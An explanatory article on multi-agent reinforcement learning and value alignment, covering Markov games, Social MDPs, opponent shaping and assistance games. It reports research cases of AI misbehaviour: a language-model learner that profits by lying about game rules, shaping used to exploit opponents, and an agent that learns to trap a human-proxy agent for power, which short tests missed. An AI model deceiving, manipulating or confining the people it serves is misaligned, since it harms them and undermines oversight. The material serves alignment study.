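# Helper and adversarial objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning for value alignment

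## Agents, rewards, and objectives that agree or conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's designer assigns to outcomes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may share a goal (a team of warehouse robots), compete (chess players), or do some of both (drivers merging onto a motorway).

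When one of the agents is a person, the designer usually intends the machine to serve that person. A *helper* is a learning agent trained to benefit another agent, while an opponent gains when the other agent loses. The other agent is often an *informed agent*, one that knows the objective the machine has to infer. This makes the value alignment problem, the problem of getting artificial systems to act on the values of the people they affect, fairly concrete, because the helper must act on preferences it cannot observe directly. How much it can learn about those preferences, and how it uses that knowledge, depends on how the two agents' objectives relate.

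### One grid, two agents

In this example, a kitchen is a grid of two rows and five columns. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row and a robot in the middle of the top row. The coffee cupboard is in the bottom left corner and the tea cupboard is in the bottom right. A cupboard opens only while the robot is in the cell directly above it. At each step, the person and the robot each move one cell left or right, or stay put. The game ends when the person has a drink.

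The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the pair of columns the two occupy. There are 25 such pairs. In two of them (both at the coffee end, or both at the tea end) she has her drink and the game is over, so 23 states remain during play. The *actions* are left, right and stay. The *reward* is a number received after each step. This person gets 1 on the step that gets her coffee, 0.5 on the step that gets her tea, and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, such as "walk towards the coffee", is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

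Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the *return*. With γ = 0.9, if both walk left immediately, the coffee arrives on the second step and her return is 0.9. If either waits a step, her return is 0.81. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance at each step that the game ends without coffee. Because both the policies and the environment can be random, an agent maximises the *expected return*, the average over all possible outcomes. Q(s,a) denotes the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

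With a single agent, this is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Such a process always has a best policy, and at least one best policy does not randomise. With a second agent, neither is guaranteed, because how good a policy is depends on the other agent's policy.

The model that takes the second agent seriously is the *Markov game*, which came to artificial intelligence from game theory, as Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. It consists of

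- a set of states;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and all the agents' actions together;
- a reward function rᵢ for each agent;
- a discount factor γ.

Three decades later, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still calls this the standard framework. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that it makes only small formal changes, replacing one action with a tuple of actions and one reward with a list of rewards. If the robot's policy never changes, the person can treat the robot as part of the environment and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. But if both are learning, the problem becomes much harder because each one's environment changes while it learns, and standard single-agent methods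 are no longer guaranteed to converge.

### Same, opposite and mixed rewards

Markov games differ most in how their agents' reward functions relate. They are usually divided into three classes, a division that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. The kitchen can illustrate all three if each agent commits to one end before the first step and then walks there. Only the robot's reward changes across the tables below. Each cell gives her return first and the robot's second.

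In a *common-payoff game* all agents receive the same reward.

| | Robot goes to coffee | Robot goes to tea |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes to coffee** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| **Person goes to tea** | 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest, but the two agents still have to coordinate, and they can miss the best outcome even though it is obvious. If each expects the other to go to the tea, neither gains by going to the coffee alone. Game theorists call such a combination, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, a *Nash equilibrium*, and this game has a good one and a poor one. Garrido-Merchán gives a harder case. Two agents with three actions each share a reward of 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They receive −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for every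 other combination. While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent receives an average of −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. It therefore drifts to the third, its partner does the same, and the pair ends up with 4 when 10 was available.

In a *zero-sum game* one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss.

| | Robot goes to coffee | Robot goes to tea |
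|---|---|---|
| **Person goes to coffee** | 0.9, −0.9 | 0, 0 |
| **Person goes to tea** | 0, 0 | 0.45, −0.45 |

Without the commitment, the robot would stand still and she would get nothing. If she always went to the coffee, the robot would always go to the tea. The best she can guarantee is 0.3, by choosing at random, with a one-third chance of coffee and a two-thirds chance of tea. She goes to her favourite cupboard less often because the robot has more reason to stay away from it.

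Littman tested how this affects learning agents in a two-player soccer game on a grid of four rows by five columns. A player who tries to enter an occupied square loses the ball to the player there, so a defender should stand where the attacker wants to go. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which settles on the single action with the highest estimated value, and two with minimax-Q, which looks for the mixture of actions with the best worst case. The Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner won 99.5 per cent of its games against a random player and 76.3 per cent against a hand-written one, better than either minimax-Q policy. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither Q-learner won a single game against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent, short of the even score expected in theory, apparently because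 a million steps of training had not been enough. Any predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence that an opponent with enough training will find, and the earlier wins did not reveal this weakness.

In a *mixed-motive game*, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the robot belongs to a flatmate who wants the tea cupboard open, so the robot receives a reward of 1 for tea and 0.5 for coffee.

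| | Robot goes to coffee | Robot goes to tea |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes to coffee** | 0.9, 0.45 | 0, 0 |
| **Person goes to tea** | 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.9 |

The human and the robot both want to meet, but they prefer different places. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each randomises, choosing its preferred place more often, and they miss each other so often that each has an expected reward of only 0.3. This is also the most she could guarantee herself against a robot trying to minimise her reward, although this robot has no such objective.

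Agents with different owners usually have mixed motives. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, give the example of software agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm that have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All of them want the aid delivered, but the charity wants it to go by need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to limit its costs. Carichon and colleagues also warn that one research community uses "alignment" to mean agreement among the agents' objectives, while another uses it to mean agreement with human values. Agreement among the agents does not guarantee agreement with human values, because the agents may all agree on an unjust delivery schedule.

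### Reading a reward off behaviour

The tables apply when both sides know the payoffs, but a helper usually does not know the person's payoffs. The *reward parameter* θ is the hidden quantity that determines the informed agent's reward function. For the person above, θ = coffee, and for someone with the two numbers swapped, θ = tea.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from what an agent does to the reward it seems to be pursuing. Many reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. Some methods pick one of them by a rule of thumb; the Bayesian version keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the person acts:

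new belief in θ ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old belief in θ

This needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that they always take the best action, one slip would rule out the truth for good. The common remedy is the *softmax* model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

The person is more likely to choose better actions but can still choose worse ones. β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best action. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe such a person as "noisily expert".

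Suppose that one morning both cupboards are open and the robot merely watches. For a coffee drinker in the middle of the row, stepping left is worth 0.9, staying put 0.81, and stepping right 0.729, since she would have to come all the way back. With β = 10 the softmax model turns these values into probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. For a tea drinker the figures for left and right change places. The robot starts with even odds and sees her step left:

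P(coffee | left) = (0.63 × 0.5) / (0.63 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5) ≈ 0.85

If she had stayed put, the robot's belief would not have changed, because both kinds of drinker stay put equally often. With β = 1 instead of 10, the same step to the left would have raised the belief only to 0.54. The two calculations differ only in how careful the robot assumes she is, and it has no direct way to check that assumption.

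The helper faces *partial observability*. In a partially observable decision process, the agent does not see the full state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and acts on its belief about the state. The helper's problem takes this form if θ is counted as a part of the state that only the person can see. Her step to the left then works like a reading from an imperfect sensor. The sensor in Garrido-Merchán's example happens to give evidence of the same strength. It is right 85 per cent of the time, so one reading takes a belief from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second that agrees takes it to 0.97.

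### Knowing, promoting and leaving room

A machine that has learned a person's reward function is not necessarily aligned with her, because it could adopt that function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from a person's behaviour that she wants coffee. The robot should help her get coffee, not seek coffee for itself. Its fixed objective should be to maximise *her* reward, which it can do better as it learns what that reward is. The formal version is a common-payoff game, now usually called an assistance game, in which only the person knows the reward parameters θ.

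Writing the reward by hand instead has a poor record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. They argue that, unlike a human employee, who has his own desires, a machine is misaligned only because it lacks information the designer has, since a designer who could state the correct reward could program it in. This is plausible for a robot that maximises whatever reward it receives, but the kitchen example suggests that missing information is about a third of the problem.

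Here, a machine *knows* a preference when its belief is concentrated on the true θ. The opponent in the zero-sum table needs this knowledge as much as a helper does. Its best policy is to go to the coffee one time in three, a fraction that follows from how much more she likes coffee than tea. The belief of 0.85 that the robot gained by watching her would be equally useful to it in the first and second tables.

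A machine will promote a person's preferences only if its own reward rises when hers does. This link comes from the reward function, and the machine cannot acquire it by observing her.

*Leaving her free* to pursue her preferences is a separate requirement, and even a well-informed helper with the right objective may fail to meet it. Suppose the robot can also press a switch that unlocks both cupboards but takes effect slowly, so that she gets her drink on the third step. Her return is then 0.81, whichever drink she prefers. Alternatively, the robot can walk straight to the coffee end and let her follow. If it believes with probability 0.85 that she prefers coffee, this gives her an expected return of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.83, so a helper that maximises her expected return takes her to the coffee and leaves the tea locked. The switch is the better choice only while that probability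 is below 0.8. Such a helper therefore stops leaving the decision to her once it is fairly sure of her preference, even though it may be wrong. Conversely, a timer that unlocks both cupboards every morning leaves her entirely free, although it has no information about her preferences and no reward that depends on them. A designer who values her freedom of choice for its own sake has to add it to the objective, for instance through empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states.

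## Choosing how much one agent's reward counts for another

A designer can choose any point on the continuous range between a robot that shares the person's reward and one that loses whatever she gains. The flatmate's robot from the kitchen earns 1 for tea and 0.5 for coffee. If it also receives w times whatever the person earns, the coffee end is worth 0.45 + 0.9w to it and the tea end 0.9 + 0.45w. When w is above 1, the robot does better by taking her to the coffee. Between 0 and 1, it still heads for the tea, although her reward adds to its own. At w = −1, it loses whatever she gains, but it still opens the tea cupboard because its own reward for tea outweighs that loss. It does best to stand in the middle and keep both cupboards shut only when w is below −2. The sign of w alone therefore doesn't determine how the robot will treat her, because that also depends on which drink the robot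 favours and how strongly. A pure helper gets no reward of its own for either drink, so its whole reward is w times hers.

### Social MDPs

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, build on an earlier model of theirs, the Social MDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process), which gives every agent a reward of this kind. An agent's *physical goal* is a state of the world, such as an axe lying next to a tree. Its *social goal* is a coefficient times its estimate of another agent's reward:

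Rᵢ = r(gᵢ) + w · R̃ⱼ

Here gᵢ is agent i's physical goal and the tilde marks an estimate. A large positive coefficient makes the agent help the other, a large negative one makes it hinder the other, and zero reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process.

The tilde matters in practice because the robot acts on an estimate of the person's reward. Suppose the kitchen robot believes with probability p that she prefers coffee. Going to the coffee instead of the tea raises her expected return by 0.45(2p − 1) and lowers the return from the robot's own goal by 0.45, so the robot goes to the coffee only if w is above 1/(2p − 1). If it is certain she prefers coffee, that threshold is 1. At p = 0.85, its belief after watching her take one step, the threshold is 1.43, and at p = 0.5 no weight is large enough. A designer can't make up for a poor estimate by raising w. If the robot wrongly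 believes she prefers tea, a higher w gives it more reason to go to the tea.

The estimate is also recursive, since the other agent's reward may contain an estimate of the first agent's. Social MDPs cut off the regress by levels. At level 0 an agent has only a physical goal. At level 1 it has a social goal too, but assumes that the others have only physical goals. At level 2 it assumes that the others are level-1 agents, and so on. To choose an action at level 2, an agent

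1. starts with even odds over the other's physical and social goals;
2. works out, for each combination of goals, how a level-1 agent would act, using the same softmax model of noisy choice as in the kitchen;
3. compares these predictions with what the other agent has just done and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule;
4. takes the action with the highest expected return, averaged over those beliefs.

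Step 2 requires solving the level-1 problem, which requires solving ordinary decision processes at level 0, so the running time grows with the number of levels.

The extra level helps the robot avoid misreading the person's motives. Suppose the person walks towards the tea because she knows that the flatmate wants it. A level-1 robot can infer only that she likes tea, while a level-2 robot can also consider that she is being polite. Tejwani and colleagues note that level 1 is mathematically equivalent to economist David K. Levine's 1998 model of altruism and spite. They know of no counterpart in economics for level 2, where one agent can help a second whose goal is to help a third.

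### Five interactions, and a sign that can flip

A single coefficient can express only helping and hindering. Microsociologists, who study face-to-face behaviour, distinguish five basic interactions, and Tejwani and colleagues define a reward for each. At level 2, the agent keeps its own physical goal and adds the following rewards:

| Interaction | What the agent adds to its own goal |
|---|---|
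| Cooperation | The other's estimated reward |
| Conflict | Minus the other's estimated reward |
| Competition | Plus or minus the other's estimated reward, depending on what the other seems to intend |
| Coercion | Its own goal a second time, plus or minus the other's estimated reward, again depending on intention |
| Exchange | The other's estimated reward and a small extra multiple of the other's goal; undefined unless the other also wants to exchange |

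They tested these rewards in a 10 × 10 grid, where two robots push an axe, a log or a water bucket to a tree or a construction site. The robots' physical goals could be the same or different, and each robot could have any of the five social goals or none, which makes 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 scenarios. Twelve people recruited online watched a video of every scenario and, after each move, rated their confidence that they were seeing each kind of interaction. By the end of a video, their most confident label matched the intended interaction 82 per cent of the time. Given the same videos, the model got 73 per cent right, compared with 46 per cent for an older method called inverse planning. The model's confidence in each interaction correlated with the human ratings at 0.78.

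These results support the claim that people can recognise the behaviour the rewards produce. They are weaker evidence that the model identifies social behaviour well in general, because a Social MDP also controlled one of the robots in every video, which gave the model an advantage over the other methods. Most of its lead comes from interactions that earlier methods could not represent. It scored 85 per cent on cooperation, against 76 for inverse planning, and 81 per cent on exchange, against 20. The judges also did not have to say whether the helped robot ended up better off, which the owner of a helper would want to know.

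Competition deserves the most caution from a designer. A cooperating agent adds the other's reward whatever the other intends, but a competing agent reverses the sign when its reading of the other's intentions changes, so a misreading can turn a mild rival into an opponent. Competition was also the hardest interaction to identify. The judges labelled it correctly 62 per cent of the time and the model 47 per cent. In one scenario, the judges recognised that the robots had no social goals, but the model put the probability that they were competing at about 60 per cent.

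### Does a neutral machine leave people as well off?

With w = 0 the machine neither helps nor hinders on purpose, and one might expect it to be harmless on average. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three connected posts, test this expectation by asking which positions are good for each agent. Their measure is POWER, the average value an agent can obtain from a state across many possible reward functions. A state with high POWER has high *instrumental value*: it is a good place to start from whatever the agent turns out to want. (Empowerment, by contrast, makes no reference to rewards.)

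With a single agent, each reward function has a best policy with a definite value. A game between two agents may have several equilibria with different values, so the reward functions alone may not determine a single value. Harris and simonsdsuo avoid this problem by fixing the order in which the agents learn. Their agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI.

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H and R_A, from a joint distribution. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for every state.
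2. Train H to act optimally for R_H while A moves at random. This stands for people who learned to live in a world without the AI.
3. Freeze H's policy, π_H, and train A to act optimally for R_A against it, which gives the policy π_A.
4. Let the two policies play together, record what each agent obtains from every starting state, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

The POWER of H at state s is then

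POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is H's expected return from s. The definition for A is the same with the agents exchanged. Subtracting R_H(s) removes the reward for the present state, which no choice can alter, and the factor in front converts a discounted sum into an average reward per step. H follows a policy that was optimal before A was trained and may no longer be.

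The first experiment used a three-by-three grid. Each agent can stand in any of the nine cells, including the one the other occupies, so there are 81 joint states. When the two reward functions were identical, the agents' POWERs were also identical, with a correlation of 1 across the joint states, because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment. H had the most POWER when A stood in the centre, where A has the most moves available. H even had slightly more POWER in a corner with A in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with A in a corner (0.914). A human with a perfectly aligned and more capable assistant therefore gains more from the assistant's freedom of movement than from her own.

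When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation between the POWERs fell to about −0.5. Agent A still did best in the centre and was almost unaffected by where H stood, but H now did best when A was stuck in a corner. This pattern, in which unrelated goals lead to opposed preferences about positions, is called *misalignment by default*. The experimenters also tested intermediate cases, drawing an identical pair of reward functions with probability ρ and an independent pair otherwise, which makes ρ the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between the POWERs stayed negative until ρ reached about 0.2.

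### How much weight the 0.2 can bear

It is tempting to read this figure as a minimum dose of alignment, below which a machine competes with its owner. The way the experimenters obtained it does not support that. Every reward pair has its own trained policies and its own values, and POWER is an average over pairs. Mixing the pairs therefore just mixes the averages:

POWER at ρ = ρ · (POWER at 1) + (1 − ρ) · (POWER at 0)

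The intermediate settings contain no information that was missing from the two ends. Let P be the POWER that both agents have when their rewards are identical, and H₀ and A₀ their POWERs when the rewards are independent. The covariance between the two agents' POWERs, which has the same sign as the correlation, is then

ρ² Var(P) + ρ(1 − ρ)[Cov(P, H₀) + Cov(P, A₀)] + (1 − ρ)² Cov(H₀, A₀)

The last term is the misalignment found with independent rewards. How quickly the other terms outgrow it depends on how much POWER varies from state to state on this small grid. Setting ρ = 0.2 means that a machine has a one-in-five chance of sharing its owner's goals completely, and otherwise has goals unrelated to hers. A designer who sets w = 0.2 instead builds a machine that always gives its owner's reward a small weight, which the experiment did not test.

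Correlation is also a poor measure of alignment in general, as the experimenters acknowledge. An optimiser seeks out the extremes of its reward function, and two highly correlated reward functions can still differ sharply there. Suppose a human values 99 of a hundred outcomes at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and the machine assigns them the same values. She values the hundredth at 0, but the machine values it at 1. The correlation between their rewards is 0.94, yet a machine that is free to choose will pick the hundredth outcome, which is the worst for her.

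The training order also makes the AI dominant. A has unlimited time to optimise against H's exact policy, while H can't detect that A has started to learn or adapt to it. This may be a fair model of a machine that learns far faster than people do, but a person who noticed the machine taking the centre could change her route. Which random policy A follows during H's training also matters. Harris and simonsdsuo report that in early unpublished tests, training H against a predictable A left H easier to exploit later.

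The result also depends on how the experimenters model "independent goals". They draw a separate reward for every joint state, so H's reward for standing in a given cell changes whenever A moves. The agents can walk through each other, so if each cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other. H's POWER would then depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, and the correlation over the 81 states would be exactly zero. The competition on this grid therefore comes from agents having preferences about where the other one stands. Many real pairs of goals include such preferences, but many don't, and unrelated goals without them would clash only when both agents needed the same thing, such as a cupboard.

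### What happens when the agents can get in each other's way

The third post adds physical obstruction, using a maze with 31 open cells. The agents can share a cell in one version (961 joint states) but not in the other (930), and their reward functions are independent in both. Harris and simonsdsuo ran each version with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), for which a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one, and with far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99). The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows.

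| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted, γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Letting the short-sighted agents block each other made them less opposed. When they are adjacent, each blocks one of the other's moves, so both lose POWER and both gain from keeping apart. In one pair of states, H is in the same cell while A is either beside it in a corridor or farther away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, H had more POWER with A in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because A had fewer options in the corridor. When they could block each other, the order reversed (0.640 in the corridor, 0.651 at the junction).

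The far-sighted agents became more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and A's POWER was highest when H was inside it and A was two steps away from being able to seal the exit. Nobody had given A a reward for trapping H, but confining H gave A more control over which joint states came next, which was useful for many of the reward functions A might have had. The effect appeared rather abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. This is awkward for anyone testing a machine, because a trial with a short horizon would not have revealed the behaviour.

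The differences between the two columns are probably more informative than any single figure, because all four cases include the joint-state rewards. However, these results come from only one maze. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, and note that real rewards are sparser than numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

### When both agents keep learning

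Agent H could not respond to agent A, but in most mixed-motive settings both sides adapt. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. Defecting always gives an agent a higher reward within a round, but because the rounds repeat, each agent can base its later moves on the other's earlier ones. The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move.

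Ordinary learners rarely find it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents that each improve their own return and treat the other as a fixed part of the environment. The agents ended up with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA, started a line of work called *opponent shaping*. (The other agent need not be an opponent in the strict sense; the method applies whenever interests partly diverge.)

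Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes φ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(φ₁, φ₂). A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take an ordinary learning step, Δφ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to φ₂. It then tries to increase its own return *after* that step:

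V₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂) ≈ V₁(φ₁, φ₂) + (Δφ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

Because Δφ₂ itself depends on φ₁, the agent's update gains a second term:

change in φ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ gives the changes in the other's policy that would benefit this agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ gives the effect of this agent's behaviour on what the other learns. Together they steer the other's learning towards what suits the first agent. If defection today teaches the other to defect tomorrow, this term makes it count against defecting.

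Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary learners, and their average reward rose to −1.06. In a second game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly, not far above the 50 per cent expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

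The mixed pairing bears most directly on the question of manipulation. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Two ordinary learners together averaged −1.99 each, so the ordinary learner gained from being shaped, though the LOLA agent gained more. The ordinary learner would have averaged −1.04 if it had also used LOLA. An agent that assumed it was facing a LOLA agent, and tried to shape that agent's shaping, averaged −1.17 against one, worse than if it had simply used LOLA.

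A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. As a result, LOLA can push a pair of agents away from stable outcomes where ordinary learning would have settled.

### A weight that depends on past treatment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce opponent shaping to a simpler rule. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from that state. They assume that both agents try to maximise their own return and that the other chooses by the softmax model. Shaping then amounts to replacing agent 1's advantage at time t, written A¹ₜ, with

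A¹ₜ + βγ · (sum over earlier steps k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

where A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage and β is the reliability parameter of the softmax model. This has the same form as the reward of a Social MDP, one's own interest plus a weight times the other's, except that the weight now changes with experience. It is positive when recent interaction has gone well for agent 1 and negative when it has gone badly.

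For example, take β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a cooperative act with an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for the other agent. If the only earlier step had an advantage of +1 for agent 1, the corrected advantage is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, and learning makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier step had an advantage of −1, the result is −1.31, and cooperation becomes less likely. This is roughly tit-for-tat, which is also what the trained agents played. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb a pair that has reached one. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, and the term does not help a pair leave it.

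A natural alternative is to set w = 1 and have every agent maximise the sum of all rewards. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches in a bargaining game between language models. In each round both players receive a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then claim coins, which the game divides in proportion when the claims add up to too much. The pair does best if both tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes everything. The average rewards per round were:

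| First player | Second player | First receives | Second receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

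The fixed weight gives the best result when all agents use it, but the worst result for an agent that uses it with a selfish partner. Advantage Alignment agents do somewhat worse with each other but avoid most of the loss with a selfish partner. However, the last row shows that they took more than their share when their partner cooperated unconditionally. The method is also somewhat fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different language model and the same settings broke down.

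Piche and colleagues also trained a self-interested learner against fixed partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning effort, the learner began to profit after about 50 training steps, partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of learner ended up cooperating, because no other strategy earned more reward. Shaping can also be used directly for exploitation. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a method that language-model agents used to steer their opponents into outcomes that left the opponents exploitable.

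Cooperation thus emerges when the agents meet repeatedly, care enough about later rounds, and can each punish the other for exploiting it. A person dealing with a machine may meet the first two conditions but not the third. She learns slowly, she may not notice what the machine is doing, and if she trusts it, she behaves much like the unconditional cooperator in the last row of the table. Training with Advantage Alignment also uses the other agent's advantages. A simulator can supply these for another program, but a machine would have to estimate them for a person.

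Reciprocity is a poor model for a helper in any case. If the two agents share a reward, their advantages are equal, and the corrected advantage becomes Aₜ multiplied by (1 + βγ × the weighted sum of past advantages). With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that multiplier turns negative once the sum falls below about −1.1. After a bad enough run, the rule would make the robot *less* likely to take actions that are good for them both. In the kitchen example, the robot could learn to keep the coffee cupboard shut because the person had walked the wrong way earlier. Such a threat can keep a selfish partner cooperating, but it also punishes a person who has simply made a mistake.

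## Making the helper share a goal it does not know

A pure helper has no goal of its own to bargain for, so it doesn't need the threats and reciprocity that keep selfish partners cooperating. Its difficulty is earning a reward that depends on something only the person knows. The *assistance game* formalizes this problem.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a Markov game between a person H and a robot R, with a set S of states that both players see and two sets of actions, A_H for the person and A_R for the robot. To the usual parts of a Markov game it adds

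- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one; only the person sees it, and it stays the same throughout the game;
- one reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.

Play starts with a draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both try to maximise the same expected return. θ can be anything that defines the shared task. For a programming assistant, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that θ could be the set of tests the finished code should pass.

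The robot's policy may depend on the states and actions so far, but not on θ or on the rewards it has collected. The robot is trying to increase a reward it never observes, and apart from the prior, its only evidence about that reward is the person's behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell used the term "assistance game" broadly and included the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person turn it off.

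### From hidden goals to a person who can teach

Before the idea had its present name, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined a *hidden-goal Markov decision process* in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and then takes turns with an assistant that sees the state and her actions but never the goal. All rewards are defined from her point of view, but only the assistant optimises. Her policy, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, is a fixed part of the environment and need not be a good one.

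An assistant that doesn't know the goal faces a collection of Markov decision processes, one for each possible goal, without knowing which one it is in. Fern and colleagues prove that in the worst case this is no easier than partial observability in general, even though the hidden goal never changes during an episode. Deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete (nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems). This holds even if the environment contains no randomness, because the person's random behaviour can supply it. The hard cases are odd ones, though, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help.

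The assistant can do much better when the person is competent and help can't hurt. In a restricted version of the model, the assistant prepares for one possible next action at each step and earns a bonus of 1 if that action suits the person's goal. A simple policy that always prepares for the most likely action loses, on average, no more bonuses than the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal was at the start. With 1,024 equally likely folders and a person who acts predictably, the limit is ten bonuses, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining folders.

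Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal model as a special case of theirs, and say the key difference is how each model treats the person. The hidden-goal model treats her as part of the environment, so she can't change her behaviour to inform the robot. In their model she is a second player with the same reward, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the designer wrote neither teaching nor learning into the objective.

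### A prize on the left or the right

A small game illustrates this. A prize lies on the left or the right with equal probability, and only the person knows where. She takes one step, which earns 0.2 if it is towards the prize and nothing otherwise. The helper sees the step and then picks a side, earning 1 if the prize is there. Both players receive the sum of these rewards.

If the helper goes the way she stepped, they get 1.2 every time. If it ignores the step and guesses, they get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so the information in her step is worth 0.5. She would have stepped towards the prize anyway for the sake of the 0.2, which means that teaching costs her nothing here. (Against an opponent trying to keep her from the prize, the same step would give her away.)

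The person's step to the left is evidence of a prize on the left only because she would have stepped right for a prize on the right. More generally, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the robot's belief update as depending on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done under other values of θ. The two players therefore need a shared code, and two codes work in this game.

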